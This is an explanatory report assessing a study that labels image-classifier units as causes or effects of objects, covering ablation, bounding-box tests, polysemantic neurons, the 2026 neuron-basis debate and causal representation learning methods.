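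Joshi and colleagues also warn that units aren't necessarily the mechanism just because changing them changes the output. Other units might do the same job, and the network might manage without the ones tested. The ski-resort experiment holds up fairly well here because it included both removing the 20 units and keeping only those units. Without them, the network performed close to chance, and with only them it did nearly as well as before. This was an average over photographs, though, and it doesn't rule out that another set of units could have done almost as well.

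A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes", though some of these verbs may just be habits of the field.

### Whether asphalt brings cars

None of these experiments can show that the presence of asphalt causes cars to be there. Chalupka and colleagues define an edit as a change to the pixels that leaves the world they depict as it was, so it cleanly tests the person or classifier looking at the picture. Painting gravel over the road in a photograph may change the asphalt unit and the car score, but it doesn't change where people park. In a rendered scene, removing the asphalt removes the car only if the programmer has written a rule to do so, in which case the experiment reveals only that rule.

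Ablation doesn't separate causes from effects either. Snow and mountains are part of why people build a ski resort in a place, while many of the houses are there because of the resort. But the snow, mountain and house units were all among the four that mattered most, and zeroing any of them made the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

In an image generator, the units produce the picture, so changing them can change what it shows, but this still doesn't reveal whether one object causes another in the world. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 "door" units in a network that generates pictures of churches. They could easily add doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees or the sky. The generator had learned from its training pictures where doors usually appear, and it would have learned the same pattern whether the building was the cause of the door or its effect.

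To find out whether asphalt brings cars, someone would have to pave a random selection of gravel tracks, leave the rest unpaved, and count the cars on both.

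## What the results say about how networks encode objects

Nobody can run a randomised experiment for every unit and category, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues relied on the expectation that many effects of an object are parts of it and so lie inside its bounding box. The object ratios of the top-scoring units were consistent with this expectation in all twenty categories.

The group concluded that anticausal features tend to be object features. The anticausal units might be *part detectors*, meaning units whose values rise when a particular part, such as a wheel, comes into view. The network would then encode a car as a set of parts, with the surroundings in other units. The result supports this interpretation only if effects are mostly parts, the box separates parts from everything else, and each unit stands for one thing.

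### Where causes and effects lie

The bounding box separates wheels from most of the asphalt, but causes and effects can both lie on either side of it.

| | Inside the car's box | Outside the car's box |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the car | Wheels | Shadow on the road |
| Cause of the car | Asphalt visible between the wheels | Asphalt ahead of the car |
| Neither | Lamppost in front of the car | Clouds |

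A unit that responds to shadows may have a low object ratio even though it signals an effect of the car. The blackout removes the lamppost along with the car, so a unit that responds to the lamppost may have a high object ratio even though the lamppost is not an effect of the car.

Some effects lie inside the box without being parts of the object. People sit on a sofa because it is there, and the box around the sofa includes much of their bodies. For the category "person", many effects lie outside the box, since people bring umbrellas, cups and skis with them. If NCC detects effects, the object ratios should therefore differ less for people than for aeroplanes, which bring little besides their own parts. Four categories broke the pattern in the comparison of the top 20% of units, but the paper doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether "person" was one of them.

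A difference in averages can hold even if a few anticausal units respond to shadows or lampposts, but it doesn't show that most of them respond to parts of the object. Suppose the five most anticausal units for cars have object ratios of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the five most causal ones have 0.15 each. The averages are 0.24 and 0.15, so cars count towards the twenty out of twenty, even though only one of the anticausal units depends much on the car.

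The group also predicted that causal features would have little or no link with the surroundings. Under the paper's definitions, this prediction and the one about objects can't both be true. The paper defines object features as those mostly active inside the box, and context features as those mostly active outside it. If 80 of 100 anticausal features and 30 of 100 causal features are object features, then 20 of the anticausal features and 70 of the causal ones are context features. The gap between anticausal and causal features is 50 in both cases.

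The prediction makes sense for the two ratios, because a single unit can score high on both. But if the anticausal units responded to wheels and the causal ones to asphalt, blacking out the surroundings should change the causal units more. The group found no consistent difference between the two.

The context ratio may explain the missing difference, if its sums include photographs without the object. In that case, when cars appear in one photograph in ten, nine tenths of the terms measure how far a unit's value is from its value for a blank picture. We learn little about asphalt from those terms, so the missing difference is weak evidence against the idea that some units respond to wheels and others to asphalt.

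### Parts, whole objects and the training task

A high object ratio doesn't distinguish a unit that responds to wheels from one that responds to the whole car. A car is neither a cause nor an effect of itself, so the definitions of causal and anticausal features don't apply to a whole-car unit. NCC might well classify it as anticausal anyway, as in the earlier model of a hundred noisy units.

Earlier work gives good reason to expect such units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognise scenes and found that it had developed object detectors without being taught what an object was. They explain that scenes consist of objects, so finding the objects helps to recognise the scene. Lopez-Paz and colleagues cite this work to support their premise that the last layers of a network respond to well-localised things. But it is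 stronger evidence for object detectors than for part detectors. Bau and colleagues later examined a place-recognition network that had units for both, but for more kinds of object than of part.

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) looked for parts directly, in networks with the same design but different training. One was trained to detect objects and draw boxes around them, another to classify whole images, and a third to recognise 205 kinds of scene from 2.5 million pictures. Parts emerged most clearly in the object-detection network, especially in its higher layers. The scene network scored 6.1 points lower than the object-detection network at detecting parts. A deeper object-detection network did better than a shallower one. The study concludes that a network seems to learn parts to the degree that its task requires them.

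The ResNet in the causal experiment was trained to classify whole images, without bounding boxes. Its 1,000 categories include sports cars, convertibles and car wheels, so training could favour features for both whole cars and their parts. The experiment blacked out the entire bounding box, which doesn't distinguish units that respond to whole cars from units that respond to parts. Blacking out only the wheels, then only the doors and windows, could separate them. A wheel unit's activation would change only when the wheels were hidden, while a whole-car unit's would change a little each time.

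It is also unclear what it means for a unit in a vision transformer to respond to something inside a box. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* reports that the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on such a network often correspond to an object part, a texture or an element of the scene. Parts and surroundings can therefore have separate latents. But some latents, like the "Despair" one that responds to spilled pills, are not localised.

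Lopez-Paz and colleagues define an object feature by where it is active, but they measure it by which pixels change its value. These two criteria could give completely different results in a transformer. The pixel criterion is the better guide, so their measurement would transfer to transformers more easily than their definition.

### Objects without their usual companions

If a network encoded objects only by their parts, it would recognise them equally well in any surroundings. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, while repeating an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They trained a 50-layer ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, to label 171 categories in COCO photographs. They then divided the network's average predicted probability for an object when another category was present by its average when that category was absent. A large ratio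 means that the network is much more confident when the other category is in the photograph, as it is for skis when people are present.

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that show an object above pictures that don't, and a perfect score is 100. For the twenty categories with the largest ratios, Singh and colleagues had found a mean average precision of 66.2 when the object appeared with its usual companion and 24.5 when it appeared without it. Kim and colleagues got 65.0 and 23.9.

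The drop overstates how much worse the network becomes, because average precision also depends on how many pictures show the object. The test set had 984 pictures of skis with people, 9 of skis without people, and 39,511 without skis. If 40 pictures without skis scored higher than every picture with skis, and the rest scored lower, average precision would be about 87 for skis with people and about 11 for skis without people, even though the network would be equally good at spotting both.

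A result on clothing avoids this problem because it measures how often the correct attribute was among the network's three highest predictions, which doesn't depend on the number of other pictures. That rate fell from 17.8% to 4.9% in the original study and from 19.2% to 5.6% in the repeat. So networks do rely on context, sometimes heavily. It is unclear how typical this is, because the researchers chose the categories for their large ratios. On the full test set, the sixty other object categories in COCO averaged 75.4 in the original study.

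A class score can partly measure other things that often appear with the object, and this can mislead a direction test. If a network's ski score rises when people are in view, a unit that responds to people will be more strongly related to that score than skis alone would explain. The test may then label the unit an effect of skis, even though the skis are there because people brought them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues did not use skis as a category, but they did use bottles, chairs and dining tables, which often appear together.

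### One unit for wheels and asphalt

So far, this report has treated each unit as representing one thing. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A direction test can give a clear but meaningless result for such a unit.

Suppose that the amount of asphalt A varies between scenes with a non-Gaussian distribution, and that

car = A + N

wheels = car + M,

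where N and M are independent Gaussian noise with the same variance. Asphalt causes cars and cars cause wheels. To keep measurement error out of the example, let the car score measure the car perfectly. If a unit responds only to asphalt, the car equals the unit plus independent noise, and an additive noise test correctly identifies the unit as a cause. If it responds only to wheels, the unit equals the car plus independent noise, and the test correctly identifies it as an effect.

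Now let a unit respond equally to both:

u = A + wheels = 2A + N + M.

The car can then be written as

car = u/2 + (N − M)/2.

Because N and M are Gaussian with equal variance, N − M is independent of N + M. N − M is also independent of A, and therefore of u. An additive noise model from the unit to the car fits the data exactly, and no such model fits in the other direction. The test therefore classifies the unit as signalling a cause of cars, although half of what the unit responds to is wheels.

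If the unit responded almost entirely to wheels and only slightly to asphalt, the same test would label it an effect. The label depends on how the network weights the two, and those weights can change without anything changing in the street. The unit also has no correct label, because laying more asphalt would raise its value and bring more cars, while leaning spare wheels against a garage wall would raise its value without bringing any.

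A network can also spread one thing over several units. If one unit has the value wheels + asphalt and another has wheels − asphalt, neither is clearly a cause or an effect of the object. But half their sum is wheels, and half their difference is asphalt. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, accordingly treats features as directions (weighted combinations of the units in a layer), of which a single unit is the simplest case.

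We could run a direction test on combinations of neurons if we knew which ones to use. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* argues for using principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier, because AlexNet's codes are spread over many neurons. Principal components are the uncorrelated combinations that capture the most variation. They may describe a layer well, but because they must be uncorrelated, they can't separate wheels from asphalt, which are correlated in the world.

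Sparse autoencoders don't impose that restriction. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to split some polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, into parts that each respond to fewer things. The autoencoders' latents are never negative and mostly zero, so NCC would have to be retrained before it could be applied to them.

### The 2026 debate about neurons

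How much this matters for the causal experiment depends on how often units (usually called "neurons") mix unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) considered mixing common enough to make neurons a poor basis for understanding a network, citing a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more features than neurons represents them by overlapping combinations of neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Even on this view, the mixing was uneven. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers, notes that many neurons in InceptionV1's early layers clearly match single features, such as curves.

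*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. When they first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has now retrained the network with an improved architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to faults in the architecture and weak tools rather than a shortage of neurons.

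Two further observations support that account. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. And according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the famous neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

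In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection concerns the largest models, so it doesn't count against the findings on InceptionV1, which is small and old. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis.

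For image classifiers, the retraining result is the strongest evidence in the debate, but it doesn't show what the units in the causal experiment were like. Cammarata found that the original InceptionV1 design still produces messy deep layers, while the improved design doesn't. The causal experiment used a third design, an 18-layer ResNet, whose last layer could resemble either. If it resembles the improved network, its units may be easy to interpret without being part detectors, since Cammarata's own example of a typical neuron detects whole cars.

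A neuron can also be perfectly clean in Cammarata's sense and still have no single causal direction. For example, a neuron for dark circles detects a single feature, but it would respond both to wheels, which are there because of the car, and to manhole covers, which are there because of the road.

Cammarata's explanation for most of the remaining mixtures makes this more likely. In *recursive generalization*, a neuron gradually comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Such a mixture is easier to understand than an arbitrary one, but it can do more harm to a direction test. Wheels and asphalt are related, yet they lie on opposite sides of the car in the causal order, and a neuron that responds to both mixes the two sides. If a neuron responds to wheels and, for no reason, to violins,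 the violins only add noise to its plot against the car score.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the other recent results that favour neurons come from language models. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It activates for two unrelated topics, religion and computer security, but its output is the same in both cases.

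Even if each neuron in an image classifier contributed only one concept, that wouldn't make the causal labels reliable. A neuron that raises the car score whenever it detects wheels or asphalt contributes only the concept "car", so Shone and Dunlap's measure would presumably count it as clean. But a scatterplot for NCC shows the neuron's value, which mixes a cause of cars (asphalt) with an effect of them (wheels).

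In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each input raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one clearly dominant role, though the group calls some "genuinely polysemantic". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

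*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, extended the test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9% falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rises about twentyfold, so larger models look cleaner by share but not by number. Neither measure shows whether each neuron has only one meaning.

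| Source | Networks studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | InceptionV1, retrained (images) | 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B (language) | About 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately |
| *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* | AlexNet (images) | Principal components explain the network better than neurons |
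| *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* | InceptionV1 (images) | Sparse autoencoders split some mixed neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Language models | Two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| Tigges and colleagues | One language model | Most neurons have one dominant role |
| Arora and colleagues | Language models | Neurons as sparse as sparse autoencoders |
| inneratom-ai | 23 language models | Larger models need a smaller share of neurons but a greater number |

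The image results disagree less than they appear to. AlexNet and the original InceptionV1 are both early designs, and the ResNet came soon after them, in 2015. Cammarata accepts that the deep layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret. Before running NCC on the ResNet again, it would help to sort its 512 units by hand into those for wheels, whole cars, roads and mixtures, and keep only the units that can be classed as a cause or an effect.

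## Whether anticausal features make classifiers more reliable

Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that anticausal features might help to locate objects whatever their surroundings, and that NCC might serve as a training penalty that pushes a network towards causal or anticausal features. They tested neither idea and left improvements to computer vision outside the scope of their paper.

The first suggestion goes further than their measurements support. If a unit works in any surroundings, blacking out the surroundings should hardly change its value. But the anticausal units depended more on the object than the causal ones did, without having consistently lower context ratios. Finding where an object is would also require the grids that the ResNet averages to get the units.

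Still, better features might solve a real problem. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a system that normally recognises cows but misses one standing on a beach. Whether anticausal features would prevent such mistakes depends on how the new photographs differ from the training ones.

### What stays the same when conditions change

If a cause and its mechanism are independent, one can change without the other. Schölkopf and colleagues apply this to prediction. When the object causes the feature, the distribution of the feature given the object should stay the same even if the object becomes rarer, but the probability of the object given the feature will change.

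Suppose the wheel unit is high in 90% of photographs with a car and in 10% of those without one. By Bayes' rule,

P(car | high) = 0.9 · P(car) / (0.9 · P(car) + 0.1 · P(no car)).

The probability that a photograph with wheels shows a car is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, if half of all photographs show a car, but only 0.09/0.18, or 50%, if one in ten does. The wheels look the same in both collections, and the unit responds to them the same way, but a classifier trained on the first will be far too confident on the second.

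The mistake is easy to correct in log-odds, where the rule becomes a sum:

log-odds of a car given a high unit = log(0.9/0.1) + log(P(car)/P(no car)).

Only the last term has changed, from 0 to −2.2, so subtracting 2.2 from every car score corrects all the predictions, provided we know how common cars now are. The order of the photographs, from most to least likely to show a car, doesn't change.

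This correction assumes that photographs without cars also stay the same, which is less plausible, because "no car" is a collection of everything else rather than a mechanism. If the new photographs without cars include many bicycles, the wheel unit might be high in 40% of them instead of 10%. With cars in half of the photographs, the correct prediction would fall from 90% to 69%, although nothing about cars had changed.

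When a feature causes the object to be there, the probability of the object given the feature stays stable. For example, if photographs with asphalt became rarer but people were as likely as before to park on it, a photograph with asphalt would still be as likely to contain a car.

| | Asphalt in half of the photographs | Asphalt in a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cars among photographs with asphalt | 60% | 60% |
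| Cars among photographs without asphalt | 5% | 5% |
| Cars among all photographs | 32.5% | 16% |
| Asphalt among photographs with cars | 92% | 75% |

Here a prediction from asphalt to cars needs no correction. If a town bans cars from its centre, the first row changes and the prediction fails. Schölkopf and colleagues add that a program may need refitting even when the relation is stable, because with limited data it will learn a simple rule that fits well where there are many examples. If the data include few photographs without asphalt, the rule may fit those poorly.

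A real classifier uses both kinds of feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the causes set the starting probability and the effects then update it. If the wheel unit behaves the same way with or without asphalt, the probability of a car when the unit is high is 0.54/0.58, or 93%, on asphalt, but only 0.045/0.14, or 32%, elsewhere. On a beach where half of the photographs contain parked cars, the correct probability when the unit is high is 90%, but the classifier still gives 32%. The error comes entirely from the starting probability that the classifier learned for places without asphalt, since the wheels are as informative as before.

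So the suggestion by Lopez-Paz and colleagues has some merit, at least when what changes is where cars go. Acting on it requires knowing which features are causes and which are effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that somebody knows this beforehand, as doctors do with risk factors and symptoms. For a classifier's units, we would have to find out using NCC or some other test.

### Learning from unlabelled examples

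Schölkopf and colleagues used existing results to check whether unlabelled examples help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones. If the label causes the features, each label tends to produce its own cluster of examples, so more unlabelled examples can reveal the boundaries between clusters. If the features cause the label, unlabelled examples don't help, because the cause is independent of the mechanism that produces the label from it.

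They reviewed three published comparisons. In the first, which covered eight datasets, unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones and made no significant difference on the only causal one. The second used 26 datasets to test self-training, in which a program labels the unlabelled examples itself and then trains on them. Self-training helped on several anticausal or confounded datasets and on none of the three causal ones.

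The third comparison tested predictions of numbers instead of categories. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets that the group considered anticausal (p = 0.0156). For the nine causal datasets, p was 0.6523. The first p-value is 1/64, the lowest that a two-sided version of their test can give with seven datasets, but seven is a small sample. The high p-value for the causal datasets doesn't show that unlabelled data is useless there, and the group didn't test whether the two sets of results differ.

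Schölkopf and colleagues judged the causal direction in these datasets themselves rather than measuring it, though for the third comparison they did so before the analysis. A classification dataset could count as anticausal because of a single feature that was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. The results modestly support the general theory, but they don't show that anticausal features stay reliable when conditions change, because the unlabelled examples were meant to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

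### Using causal direction in training

NCC could act as a penalty because its output changes smoothly with its input. At each training step, one would plot the units against the class scores for a batch of photographs, run NCC on the plots, and add a penalty for every unit that doesn't look anticausal. Training would then adjust the network's weights to reduce the penalty.

However, the network could do this without changing what its units respond to. In the toy model of a hundred noisy units, the class score looked like the cause of each unit because it was the less noisy measurement. A network could therefore make an asphalt unit look anticausal by making it noisier, which would satisfy the penalty but make the classifier worse. NCC's 79% accuracy on real pairs can't be assumed to hold here, because nobody had adjusted those pairs to influence its output.

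Yang and colleagues later brought causal ideas into training in a different way. They assumed a causal model in which a hidden concept, such as "cat", produces both the image and its label, while a yes-or-no variable indicates whether the image has been altered. Their network classified 80.1% of scrambled images correctly, against 76.2% for the better of two similar networks. The scores were 74.1% against 72.7% when part of the object was masked, and 66.0% against 62.2% on a separate collection of images with unusual surroundings. The researchers used NCC only after training, to check the learned features, so these gains aren't evidence that favouring anticausal features helps.

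Carloni and Colantonio (2023), in *Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images*, do try to measure direction, but between two features in the same image rather than between a feature and the object. They work with an 18-layer ResNet's feature maps, the grids before averaging. For maps A and B, one of their two formulas is

P(A | B) = (largest value in A × largest value in B) / (sum of all values in B).

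The method takes A to be a cause of B if P(A | B) is greater than P(B | A). One formula computes both probabilities as fractions with the same numerator, so the comparison depends only on which feature map has the larger sum. If an asphalt map adds up to 20 and a wheel map to 6, the method counts asphalt as a cause of wheels. In a close-up of the same car, the wheel map might have the larger sum, which would reverse the verdict. The other formula uses a generalised average, and the map of the feature being conditioned on cancels out. Neither formula measures how the two features vary together.

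The network counts how often each map comes out as a cause and as an effect, and uses the difference to give some maps more weight. Carloni and Colantonio tried favouring causes and favouring effects, each with both graded and all-or-nothing weights.

| Maps given more weight | Breast tissue, accuracy | Prostate scans, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet) | 88.5% | 68.4% |
| Causes | 91.3%, 91.1% | 71.8%, 70.3% |
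| Effects | 90.7%, 91.6% | 70.0%, 71.1% |
| Random | 81.6%, 82.2% | 49.6%, 67.2% |

Favouring effects worked about as well as favouring causes, so the improvement probably has little to do with causal direction. Part of it may come from the search for good settings, since each weighted version was the best of 42 attempts on validation images, while the ordinary ResNet was the best of 6. The random weights are a harsh comparison because they changed at every step, so the network could never adapt to them. Carloni and Colantonio report that favouring causes made the network focus more consistently on the prostate, but they judged this from example images. They also acknowledge that comparing features in pairs can't rule out confounders.

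Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, assume that the label causes the image. They train their model to match the theory's prediction that, among examples with the same label, the learned representation has the same distribution in every *environment*, such as every hospital that supplied images. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, their method reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative they tested. This large gain suggests that the constraint is useful on these images, but the result doesn't show whether any particular feature is an effect of the disease.

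A year later, Behnam and Wang (2026) dropped the assumption in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. Their method considers three constraints, each corresponding to a different causal structure: the features are stable given the label, the label is stable given the features, or the features are stable on their own. It selects the constraint that the learned representation comes closest to satisfying. On artificial data from an anticausal structure, it chose correctly in 95% of runs with 5,000 examples and in 68% with 500.

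The method's choices for real pictures are harder to interpret. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The researchers trained on three styles at a time and tested on the fourth. The method chose the anticausal structure when they left out the paintings or the sketches, and one in which features cause the label when they left out the photographs or the cartoons. But whether a dog causes its picture doesn't depend on which style is left out. Behnam and Wang found that none of the three constraints held exactly in any of these cases, and they treat the chosen structure only as the closest fit.

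The method was still more accurate than ordinary training, scoring 64.3% against 62.2% on PACS and 78.7% against 74.3% on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources. In these tests, the ResNet that supplied the features stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, the advantage disappeared (95.0% against 95.1%). They also used accuracy on the test pictures to choose the penalty strength, a setting that ordinary training does not have.

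These choices apply to a whole dataset. Behnam and Wang also describe an extension that picks a structure for each feature separately, or none if nothing fits. That is closer to what studying a classifier's units would require. However, the extension requires data from several environments, whereas NCC requires only one collection.

### Unreliable effects and reliable causes

Even knowing the causal direction of every feature wouldn't be enough to tell which ones to trust. In Behnam and Wang's experiment with coloured digits, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They coloured each digit according to its label, so the colour is an effect of the label. The colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training sets but only 10% in the test set. With ordinary training, the network relied on the colour and scored 27.2% on the test set. Their method identified the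 structure as anticausal in 92% of runs and scored 45.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Knowing that the structure was anticausal could not separate the shape from the colour, because both count as effects in this set-up and only the shape was reliable.

The same thing happens with text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted words into documents so that the words matched the label 70% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and never in the test set. These words, too, are effects of the label. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every training set, beat ordinary training on all three collections of text, including when the misleading words came from a confounder or from selection. Across these nine comparisons, it scored 6.9 to 58.1 points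 higher than ordinary training on the test set, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on text like the training data.

One of the three collections was anticausal, because a film's genre influences how people describe its plot. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that the method works there only if each genre is equally common in every training set, for the same reason as in the wheel example.

Sreekumar and Boddeti found that their network's shortcut was also an effect of the property the network had to predict. When they intervened on the label's effects, accuracy tended to fall more in networks whose representation of the label depended more strongly on their representations of those effects. Training a network to keep these representations independent of each other on the altered examples made it more robust, provided there were enough such examples.

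A car's shadow depends on sunlight as well as on the car, so only its distribution given both should be stable. Suppose 80% of cars in sunny photographs have a visible shadow beside them, and 10% of sunny photographs without a car contain something similar. A missing shadow then divides the odds of a car by 4.5. Under cloud, hardly anything has a clear shadow, so a missing one is almost no evidence against a car. A classifier trained on sunny photographs would overlook cars on dull days because it relied on the shadow, an anticausal feature.

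An object's causes can be better evidence of it than its effects. Trains need rails everywhere and in any weather, so a picture that clearly shows the ground without rails is good evidence against a train. The presence of rails is less reliable evidence for one, because a train is more likely to be in view on a busy line than on a quiet one. Asphalt may also remain a useful clue to a vehicle at night, when the wheels are too dark to see.

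One can check stability directly with photographs taken in several kinds of conditions, by comparing each unit's values for cars in sunshine and under cloud, or on roads and on beaches. NCC would be useful in practice if its scores, computed from a single collection, could predict the result of that check. One could train one classifier on the 100 units that NCC scores as most anticausal and another on the 100 it scores as most causal, then test both on cars in unusual places. A third classifier, trained on the 100 units with the highest object ratios, would show whether NCC adds anything to blacking out the box.
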